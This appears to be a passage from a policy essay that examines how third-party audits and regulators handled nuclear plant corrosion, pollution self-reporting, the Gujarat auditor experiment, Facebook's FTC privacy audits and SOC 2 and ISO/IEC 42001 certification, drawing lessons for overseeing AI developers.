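By spring 2000 the resident inspectors had most of the evidence they needed. They knew that cooling water was leaking inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, and that the operator couldn't find the source. Staff had to clean acid off the air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. They had previously replaced the filters on the radiation monitors monthly, but now sometimes had to replace them daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust particles in the filters, which meant that something made of steel was corroding. The senior resident inspector also knew there was acid on the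 reactor head.

The inspector did not tell his supervisor or investigate further. He remembered white crystals, but not a large amount, and he trusted the plant's acid-control programme because he had reviewed it favourably the year before. One condition report from that shutdown described red-brown deposits, estimated at 15 gallons, and included photographs. The inspector told the task force he wasn't sure which report he had read, but GAO published a photograph of rust and acid on the head and stated in the caption that the resident inspector had been shown it.

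He also lacked the training to see what the deposits meant. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had received training in acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting acid-control programmes, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the NRC cancelled it in September 2001.

The leak rate looked reassuring because it stayed within the legal limit of one gallon a minute. It peaked at 0.8 gallons in the period before May 1999, then ran at 0.1 to 0.3 until the plant shut down. The peak would have triggered a supplemental inspection under the performance indicator that the NRC introduced in 2000. Tests had shown that a leak too small to measure could dissolve about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew this. The operator could meet the leak limit in the technical specifications, a binding external standard,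 while acid corroded the reactor head.

The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer and gave priority to plants in the region with worse records. For about a year from November 1998, it had one resident inspector there instead of the usual two. Its inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant in 1999, compared with a regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites.

In February 2001 a visiting team inspected the corrective action programme. There were so many condition reports that the team worked from a list of short summaries. The list summarised the report with the 15-gallon estimate in one sentence about acid leaking from "weep holes", and the team did not select it. A larger sample might have helped, and so would a summary that mentioned the colour and quantity.

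Acid had already corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse in 1998, and in August 1999 the NRC cited the operator for violations. The operator promised a better acid-control procedure and staff training. The NRC reviewed these plans but never inspected whether they had worked, although its guidance required it to. Some staff who later tried to clean the reactor head had missed the training. Others had attended but didn't understand that red-brown acid is a sign of corroding steel, even though the test at the end included a question about it.

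Engineers did not always enter faults into the plant's own programme for recording problems, because managers often assigned the repair to whoever had reported the fault. The engineering staff had shrunk from 218 people in 1991 to 123 in 2001, so few of them had time for extra work.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about how much of this the regulator could have prevented. The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily a regulator must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. GAO agreed that the law requires operators to provide such information but thought the NRC should not rely on it too much. It recommended that the NRC look for early signs of declining safety in how operators run their plants. The NRC refused, saying this would amount to managing the plants itself. The resident inspectors' experience supports GAO's view about relying on operators, since the inspectors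 had most of the evidence without the company's 2001 submissions. But more data on management might not have helped inspectors who had failed to recognise rust as a warning.

### What it took to restart

After the cavity was discovered, FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to reopen Davis-Besse, whereas the NRC had needed grounds to close the plant while it was running. The NRC set up a special oversight panel of officials from its headquarters, its regional office and the resident inspectors' office at the plant. It did so under a procedure for plants that are shut down with performance problems, although Davis-Besse had no serious findings on its record six months earlier and did not meet the formal requirement of a significant inspection finding.

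The panel drew up a checklist and held public meetings near the plant. FirstEnergy had to replace the reactor head, correct the programmes that had allowed the corrosion, and show that other safety equipment was adequate and that it was ready to operate the plant. It bought a new head and replaced the plant's management. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery.

Unlike a company considering an accounting re-audit, FirstEnergy could not decline the NRC's check. The panel examined the organisation as well as the broken part. The company could still delay its repairs, but it could not sell the plant's electricity during the delay.

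By March 2004 the shutdown and the preparations for restart had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* lists penalties of more than $5 million in an NRC fine, the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department. Together these equalled about 5% of the cost of the shutdown. In fiscal 2003 the NRC proposed far smaller penalties, totalling $120,000, against two operators for failing to give it complete and accurate information.

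The cost of a shutdown gives an operator a strong reason to complete a repair that the regulator knows about, but also a reason not to look too hard for problems that might keep the plant closed. In 2000, workers stopped cleaning the reactor head while acid was still on it, partly to keep to the restart schedule. The NRC's inspectors could have objected then, but the senior resident inspector didn't pursue the matter, and the plant restarted.

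The NRC also had to fix problems of its own, but no one could suspend its operations until it did. In November 2002, senior managers endorsed 49 of its task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In May 2004, two months after the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart, GAO reported that the agency had yet to implement more than half of its planned actions.

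The NRC permitted the restart before it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the cultural and organisational problems behind the corrosion. It continued extra inspections, including reviews of 20 assessments by outside organisations, until it was satisfied in 2009.

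## Pollution control: evidence on self-reporting and on who pays the auditor

The NRC can keep its own inspectors at every operating reactor because there are relatively few reactors, but pollution regulators have too many sites to do the same. The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Some regulators have therefore offered lower penalties to companies that report their own violations, and others have made plants hire private auditors. Researchers have studied both approaches, including in a randomised experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor.

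### When disclosure is the cheaper choice

In the standard economic model of law enforcement, a regulator catches only some violations and relies on the size of the penalty for deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to this model.

Suppose a company has broken a pollution rule and cares only about cost. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator discovers the violation without help, *S* the sanction for a violation that the company concealed, and *D* the total cost of disclosing it. The company discloses if

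*D* < *pS*.

With a 5% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty, *pS*, is $500,000. The company will report the violation if reporting costs it $400,000 in total, but not if it costs $600,000. The regulator can raise the threshold to $1 million by doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty. Raising the penalty is cheaper than hiring more inspectors, but raising it beyond what the company can pay has no further effect. A company worth $3 million can't lose more than that, so at a 5% chance of detection it won't pay more than $150,000 to report.

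Regulators can offer companies a small discount for reporting their own violations with little loss of deterrence. If breaking a rule would cost a company $500,000 on average without the discount, and it can instead report the violation and pay a certain $490,000, it has almost as much reason to comply. Kaplow and Shavell note that the regulator saves the cost of detecting the violations that companies report, and that those companies bear less risk because they exchange a small chance of a large sanction for a certain smaller one.

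Reporting was less attractive for American listed companies because a company that reported a weak financial control could still face penalties if its accounts later turned out to be wrong. A pollution regulator can promise to treat a reported violation as settled, but it controls only part of *D*, which also includes repairs, lawyers and bad publicity.

The cost of repairs alone can keep a company from disclosing a violation. Suppose a leaking treatment tank costs $2 million to replace, the penalty is $10 million, and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding the leak. If the regulator offers to waive the entire penalty, disclosure costs the company $2 million. Concealment costs it $600,000 on average, which is 5% of the $12 million it would pay for the tank and the penalty if the regulator found the leak. The company would disclose only if the chance of detection were above one in six. Penalty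 relief therefore works best for violations that are cheap to fix, and a regulator that wants to hear about expensive ones also needs a good chance of finding them itself.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered relief of this kind since 1995 under its Audit Policy. A revised version, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), took effect on 11 May 2000, and the programme was still running in 2020. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions is eligible to have the entire "gravity-based" part of its penalty waived. This part reflects how serious the violation was, not how much money the company saved by committing it.

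FedCenter, a U.S. government website on environmental rules for federal facilities, summarises the conditions. The table groups them by stage.

| Stage | What EPA requires |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The company found the violation through its own systematic and voluntary checks, outside any monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required |
| Disclosure | The company told EPA within 21 days, and did so independently of any government or private legal action |
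| Correction | The company generally fixes the problem within 60 days and agrees to take steps to prevent a recurrence |
| Record and severity | The violation is not a repeat and did not cause serious actual harm |
| Cooperation | The company works with EPA to resolve the matter |

The discovery conditions limit relief to violations that EPA might not otherwise have learned about. If a legally required test reveals a leak, the company gets no relief for reporting it.

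Repeat violations don't qualify. Under EPA's wording, as reproduced by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a violation is a repeat if it has already occurred at the same facility within the past three years, or as part of a pattern at the company's other facilities within the past five. Violations at a facility before its purchase don't count against the buyer. Without the exclusion for repeat violations, a company could break the same rule every year, report it each time and never pay the gravity-based penalty. But the exclusion removes the incentive to report a recurrence. If the company in the example above has the same problem again two years later, reporting it could cost the full $10 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $500,000.

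EPA also excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment, and those that breach the specific terms of an order or consent agreement. Waiving the penalty for a company that had poisoned a river would be hard to defend, but the policy leaves companies with the least reason to report these violations, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

EPA (2021) counts more than 10,000 companies and other entities that disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, or roughly 1,100 facilities a year. More than half of the violations were failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to tell the authorities about the hazardous chemicals they hold. Firefighters may rely on these reports, but filing a missing report costs far less than replacing a treatment tank. The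 inequality predicts this pattern, but missed reports may also be more common than other violations, or easier to find.

### Whether companies that disclosed did better afterwards

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. This is evidence that companies report their own violations because they are trying to comply, rather than to divert inspectors by admitting something minor. Regulators had treated disclosure as a sign of good conduct and moved enforcement resources away from these companies, which Toffel and Short thought the companies' later behaviour justified.

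The average combines very different results for different facilities. In a 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with more troubled records. Regulators therefore don't appear to have trusted every facility that reported its own violations, but the researchers saw no improvement at the facilities that most needed to change.

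In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them closely. Those with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of an organisation's wish to do the right thing, but can't replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

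Companies chose whether to disclose, so none of this proves that disclosure caused the improvement. A plant that hires a conscientious new environmental manager might start reporting violations and polluting less, and it might have polluted less even if EPA had offered nothing. Reduced scrutiny also complicates the comparison, because a plant with fewer inspections will usually have fewer recorded violations whatever it does. For that reason, the fall in abnormal pollution events is more convincing than a fall in recorded violations would be.

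A regulator deciding where to send inspectors can largely ignore the selection problem, because it needs to know only that disclosers tend to behave better, whatever the reason. The problem matters more if the regulator is considering making disclosure compulsory. The rule would then cover companies that had chosen not to disclose, and studies of volunteers offer little guidance on how those companies would behave.

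A regulator that rewards companies for disclosing violations by inspecting them less often should also expect somewhat fewer disclosures from them afterwards. If a company's chance of detection falls from 5% to 3% after its first report, the most it will pay to disclose another violation that would cost it $10 million if detected falls from $500,000 to $300,000.

### What auditors in Gujarat reported

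The High Court of Gujarat introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimneys, and sends a report to the plant and the pollution control board.

The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. If a plant submitted no report, the board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

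The plants, the auditors and the board all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished because the board wasn't following up on the reports, but lost.

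To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. An auditor who wants to pass a plant without attracting attention has good reason to report a figure in that range.

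### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the existing rules.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants under the reformed system, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

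False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The table compares auditors' readings with re-checks of the same pollutants at the end of the second year. Its figures are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Re-checks within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

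Under the existing system, 44% of readings should have shown a violation, and auditors reported about two-thirds of those as compliant. Some auditors still understated pollution under the reform. They reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, but only 14% of the re-checks fell there.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants in the reformed group than at plants under the old system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms volunteering for the reform. Certifying auditors more carefully would probably not have achieved it either, since these firms had the same staff and qualifications under both systems.

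The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference comes from a few very high readings at comparison plants, and capping those at the 99th percentile shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine because these plants had records of breaking the rules and also scored badly on other pollutants.

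The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, most likely because of how the board punished violations. It threatened to close plants or ordered their power disconnected in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to pollute less.

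The reform left other weaknesses in place. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and the reform had no clear effect on that share. The researchers found signs that, under the existing rules, especially dirty plants were choosing not to submit. Auditors also continued to schedule visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution-control equipment for the day, and even an accurate reading could be misleading about the rest of the season.

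### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite occasional re-checks. If fees rose without re-checks, auditors could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant.

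The evidence on paying auditors bonuses for accuracy is weaker, because the bonuses began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at comparison plants after learning that re-checks could happen there too.

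Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. For more complicated clients, such as companies whose accounts take time to learn, they suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments would also suit AI developers, whose systems take time to understand. Re-checks would be harder to copy. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same pipe within days and compare the same pollutant with a legal limit, but a developer may have changed its filter by then, and no legal limit applies to it.

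India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. The Environment Audit Rules came into force on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for certified auditors and random assignment, and are meant to supplement regulators' own monitoring. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the rules should also be judged on whether auditors' fees cover the cost of the work, because Duflo and colleagues thought that random assignment alone would not be enough if they didn't.

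## Facebook's privacy audits under orders of the Federal Trade Commission

Facebook hired its own privacy auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, but it also designed the controls that the auditor tested, whereas the plants had to meet a legal limit on pollution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered the audits in 2012 and replaced the rules for them after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. In August 2026 Meta, as the company is now called, agreed to another auditor in a settlement with state governments.

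### The 2012 order

The FTC had accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. Users could restrict their profiles to friends, but in many cases the apps their friends used could still read them. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC issued its order in July 2012. The Department of Justice (2019) attached a copy of the order to a complaint against the company.

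The order required a "comprehensive privacy program" but left most of its content to Facebook, which had to identify foreseeable risks, design reasonable controls for them and test whether the controls worked. Every two years for 20 years, an outside auditor, whom the FTC called an assessor, had to certify that the controls had given reasonable assurance throughout the reporting period.

An FTC official had to approve the auditor and had sole discretion to refuse. But the order had no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley duty to tell the auditor about serious control failures. Facebook had to keep for five years any documents that called its compliance into question and show them to the FTC on request, which was useful only if the FTC knew to ask. It had to send the FTC the first audit report, but later ones only if the FTC requested them.

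By 2015 the privacy programme consisted of nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC. Facebook's auditor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC, 2017), gave an opinion for 2015 to 2017 on the programme as Facebook's management had described it. The criteria were "Company-specific". Unlike a listed company's financial controls, Facebook's privacy controls had no recognised outside framework to meet. PwC tested the controls by questioning and observing staff and inspecting evidence. Its list of methods doesn't include re-performing a control, the strongest kind of test.

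PwC also treated Facebook, not the FTC, as its client. In June 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its audit had covered the companies Facebook had bought. PwC answered that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It addressed this answer to Facebook, which forwarded it with a reply of its own. PwC said it had read Facebook's reply and found it consistent with its own understanding, though it also offered to speak to the FTC's staff directly.

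### What PwC concluded, and what it knew

Cambridge Analytica was a data-mining firm that bought information about Facebook users from a researcher who had access to it as an app developer. According to an SEC complaint (2019), the researcher and the firm privately confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality profiles based on Facebook users' data. They did so within days of a press report in December 2015. Facebook decided that this broke its rules and told both to delete the data. In June 2016 the researcher told Facebook that he had also sold the firm a large amount of the underlying data on the same users, about 30 million people. The campaign group EPIC (2018) cited a later estimate of 87 million affected users.

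Facebook learned both facts during the period covered by PwC's audit, 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. PwC nevertheless concluded in April 2017 that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

The public record doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. EPIC obtained the audit report through a freedom-of-information request, but the FTC had fully redacted more than half of its 54 pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) found the rest inconclusive. In July 2017 Facebook and PwC sent the FTC further letters about the audit, and the legible parts don't mention Cambridge Analytica. But those letters answered questions about acquired companies, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that Facebook didn't tell PwC.

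If Facebook did not tell PwC about the matter, the audit failed for lack of disclosure. If PwC knew and still reached the same conclusion, the criteria were probably too weak. Facebook had a rule against selling user data, and it acted when the press exposed a violation. An auditor testing whether Facebook responded to violations might have counted the episode as a control that worked.

The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook considered how much money developers brought in when deciding how severely and how quickly to punish them for breaking the rules on user data. According to the complaint, Facebook did not tell its auditor about this, and none of the audit reports mentioned it. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

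Punishing violators mattered a great deal because Facebook had few other controls over outside apps, which numbered more than 36 million in 2012. It generally did not screen developers before giving them data, beyond requiring them to accept its terms. An auditor who found many cases of Facebook punishing developers could have concluded that the control was working. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare how Facebook treated large advertisers and small developers, and had little reason to do so without knowing that it treated them differently.

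The complaint also describes an automated tool that checked whether each app had a working link to a privacy policy. Facebook did not review whether the policy met the company's rules, so the tool could run as intended and still pass an app whose policy allowed the developer to sell user data. An auditor who tested only whether the tool ran as intended would have missed this design flaw.

PwC's first report, in 2013, cautioned the FTC that a lack of comprehensive monitoring made it harder to detect faulty privacy settings in apps built by other companies. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* explains that Facebook had shown PwC little evidence that it checked the information device makers gave when applying for access to its data. PwC's overall opinion was still favourable in that report and the next two. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the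 Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

### The 2019 order

The United States sued Facebook in July 2019 for violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to a $5 billion settlement. A judge approved it in April 2020, and the FTC then issued a new order, usually called the 2019 order, over the dissent of two commissioners. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) specifies the privacy programme in much more detail than the 2012 order did. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, test its safeguards at least once a year, and monitor outside developers. It must also punish developers according to the violation, their record and the law, so the practice Facebook allegedly hid from PwC now breaches the order.

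Facebook must disclose all material facts to the auditor and not misrepresent any. It must also hand over all relevant information unless it can reasonably claim legal privilege. So it could probably withhold a lawyer's memo about a control failure, but not the fact that the control had failed.

The order also sets deadlines for regular disclosures.

| What Facebook must provide | Who receives it | When |
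|---|---|---|
| Report on a "covered incident" | The auditor and the FTC | Within 30 days of confirming the incident, then every 30 days until the investigation and repairs are complete |
| Reviews of new and modified products | The auditor and the chief executive; the FTC on request | Every quarter |
| Certificate of compliance | The FTC | Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, with a broader certificate once a year |
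| The auditor's report | The FTC | Within 10 days of completion, which is due 60 days after the audit period ends |

An incident is covered if Facebook has confirmed that an outside party did, or probably did, obtain or use the data of at least 500 users in breach of Facebook's terms. The report must cover the causes, the kinds of data, the number of users affected and what Facebook has done in response. Had this rule applied in December 2015, Facebook would probably have had to tell PwC and the FTC by January 2016 about the Cambridge Analytica transfer. If the investigation had still been open in June, the next update would have had to include the sale of the underlying data. PwC would have known about both the transfer and the sale well before it wrote its opinion.

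Facebook writes the terms that define an incident, so if it allowed developers to pass on a certain kind of data, doing so would no longer count as one. The reporting deadline runs from the day Facebook confirms the breach, so a slow investigation delays the report. The definition also covers only cases in which someone probably misused data. If a safeguard had been off for a month and nobody had exploited it, Facebook would have no incident to report to the FTC, although it would have to tell the auditor if the gap was material.

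Under the 2012 order, the auditor had to describe Facebook's controls and certify that they worked. Now the auditor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. No finding may rely primarily on the assertions of Facebook's management, and the auditor must sign a statement to that effect. This allows some reliance on management, but the auditor can no longer simply accept its description of a control and check it against a few documents. If Facebook changes a safeguard during the two-year audit period, the auditor must assess the new version for the time it was in effect and explain the basis separately, which makes it harder to overlook months of failure before a late repair.

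Facebook still selects the auditor, and the FTC still has to approve the choice. The FTC can also demand the auditor's documents, and the auditor may not withhold them as confidential. The order adds a committee of independent directors, which must approve the auditor's appointment and removal. The committee meets the auditor every quarter, partly without management present, and after each audit management must show it a plan for fixing the problems. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a committee member for good-faith decisions about privacy. According to an FTC summary of the order, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, controls neither the committee nor the auditor.

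Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must sign the certificates, which state that the programme complies in all material respects and that the signatories know of no material non-compliance that Facebook hasn't corrected or disclosed to the FTC. The certificate can therefore omit a serious failure that Facebook fixes before the end of the quarter. The signatories may rely on their own knowledge, certificates from informed staff and certain internal reports, so they are fairly well protected if their staff mislead them. If they knowingly sign a false certificate, they face civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC's majority statement (2019). The White House accord for AI developers has four layers of oversight that resemble this arrangement.

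### The new auditor's findings

Under the new order, Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti as its auditor. In its 230-page first report, Protiviti said that, as the order required, it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and it described gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Protiviti credited Facebook with a real commitment to rebuilding the programme but concluded that "substantial" shortfalls remained, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

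PwC had given three favourable opinions in a row, whereas Protiviti reported gaps. The new rules probably helped make the auditor more honest, but Protiviti was also judging Facebook against more demanding requirements, on a programme that the company had only just rebuilt. And it had to list gaps, which PwC did not have to do. The public can't judge how serious the gaps were, because the copy that MLex obtained had the explanation of them blacked out, along with the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed.

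In 2023 the FTC cited the gaps when it moved to revise the order, and Meta challenged the revision in court. A judge dismissed the challenge and in January 2024 refused to halt the FTC's work during Meta's appeal, finding that the company had not shown it would be harmed, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* (2019). The dispute was also about whether the FTC can change an order that a company has already agreed to. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), last updated on 10 January 2025, lists a Commission decision on its authority to do so. It is unclear whether the FTC has pursued the revision since then, and so whether the auditor's findings have led to any new obligations for Meta.

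### The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims that its platforms harmed children, brought by 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The settlement also provides for an outside auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the auditor's terms.

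Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. In *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack call this the first time that someone other than Meta will choose who examines its product design. That seems overstated if Meta can veto every candidate. Still, the states can propose names, whereas the FTC can only accept or reject the auditor Meta selects.

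The auditor can see Meta's raw data and internal documents, interview its staff and take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Meta can ignore the auditor's other recommendations, so how the auditor grades a problem matters a lot, as it does in financial reporting.

The states must keep the audit reports confidential. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack explain that the public will get an annual summary of whether Meta has carried out the agreement and adopted the auditor's recommendations, but that Meta may leave out anything it considers non-public, proprietary or confidential. This is a modest improvement on the FTC audits, which outsiders could read only through freedom-of-information requests, with large parts missing. The auditor's role can end after five years, halfway through the agreement, while the FTC's order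 requires audits for 20 years.

Their main objection is that the settlement uses Meta's own policies to define important terms. "Harmful Experiences", for example, means behaviour that violates Meta's Community Standards, and content counts as appropriate for teenagers if Meta's setting for ages 13 and over allows it. If Meta relaxed its standards, some behaviour would no longer count as harmful in the audit, and the auditor would have no breach to report.

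The objection applies to only part of the settlement. Meta must block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m. and limit their use to two hours a day. Its system for estimating users' ages must also reach set levels of accuracy. An auditor can test whether Meta meets these requirements without consulting its policies, and Meta can't change the requirements on its own.

In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, doubted that the settlement would reveal much about harm. He called it industry self-regulation and said he could see no monitoring of internal data, though he had spent only an hour on the text. He appears to be wrong about the data, since Bansal and Hendrix describe the auditor's access to it. But that access is for checking whether Meta is carrying out the agreed measures. Meta could carry out all of them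 and receive a clean report without anyone establishing whether teenagers were better off.

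## Security and AI management certificates that developers already hold

AI developers buy some audits that no regulator has ordered, largely because business customers ask for them. These include SOC 2 audits, which cover security and data handling, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification audits, which cover how an organisation manages its AI. Both schemes have settled procedures for dealing with a failed control, but neither was written with biological weapons or escaped AI agents in mind.

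### How a SOC 2 report treats a failed control

SOC 2 stands for System and Organization Controls 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and an accounting firm does the audit. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls for meeting the criteria.

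A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a specific date. A Type 2 report covers a period, typically three to twelve months, and also whether the controls operated during that time.

In a Type 2 report, the auditor lists each control with the test and its result. Suppose a company promises to cancel the accounts of departing employees within a day, and the auditor finds that two of 25 former employees kept access for a week. The auditor records this as an exception. Management can add a response, for example that it has since automated the cancellations, but this usually goes in a section that the auditor has not tested. Customers may have to wait for the next annual report to find out whether the repair worked.

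A single exception often leaves the overall opinion unchanged. The auditor considers whether other controls still met the criterion. They might have if, for example, the former employees had also handed in the only devices that could log in. If the criterion was not met, the auditor qualifies the opinion, stating that the controls were effective except in that respect. If controls failed throughout the system, the auditor would issue an adverse opinion. A qualified SOC 2 opinion does not give any regulator the power to force a repair, although customers may demand one. The public seldom learns of a qualified opinion because companies generally share these reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

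In addition to the auditor's sampling, the AICPA's rules require management to describe significant incidents during the period that resulted from ineffective controls, and to confirm in writing that it has told the auditor about the control failures it knows of. This confirmation resembles the letter a listed company's management gives its financial auditor, but executives don't have to make the personal certifications that Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

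A report doesn't cover events after its period ends. If the period ended on 30 September and a customer wants reassurance in December, the company can supply a gap letter, also called a bridge letter, stating that its controls haven't changed materially since. These letters typically cover up to three months. Management writes them and the auditor doesn't check them, so if a control failed in October, the customer would have to trust management to disclose it.

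### How ISO/IEC 42001 treats a nonconformity

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. The auditor is a certification body, a private firm that the organisation chooses and pays. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets rules for how certification bodies work, including what they do when they find a problem.

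A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. If a developer's procedures require a risk assessment before every model release, one unsigned assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, while three releases with no assessment would probably be a major one. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also together count as a major one.

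The certification body can accept a plan for correcting a minor nonconformity. It must verify the correction of a major one before it issues a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months of the audit, it has to repeat the main part of the audit. When a company already holds a certificate, the certification body sets the deadline for correction, often around 90 days. The company therefore can't settle a major nonconformity with a written response alone, whereas it can do so for an exception in a SOC 2 report.

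The certificate lasts three years, and a surveillance audit re-examines part of the management system at least once a year. If the system fails persistently or seriously, or the company refuses an audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem, the certification body either withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope, which could leave the company with a valid certificate that no longer covers that part.

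Companies must also investigate nonconformities that they find themselves and keep records, which the auditor can read at the next visit. They must promptly tell the certification body about anything that could affect their ability to meet the standard, but a company could argue that leaving a filter off for a month did not qualify.

### What the developers' certificates cover

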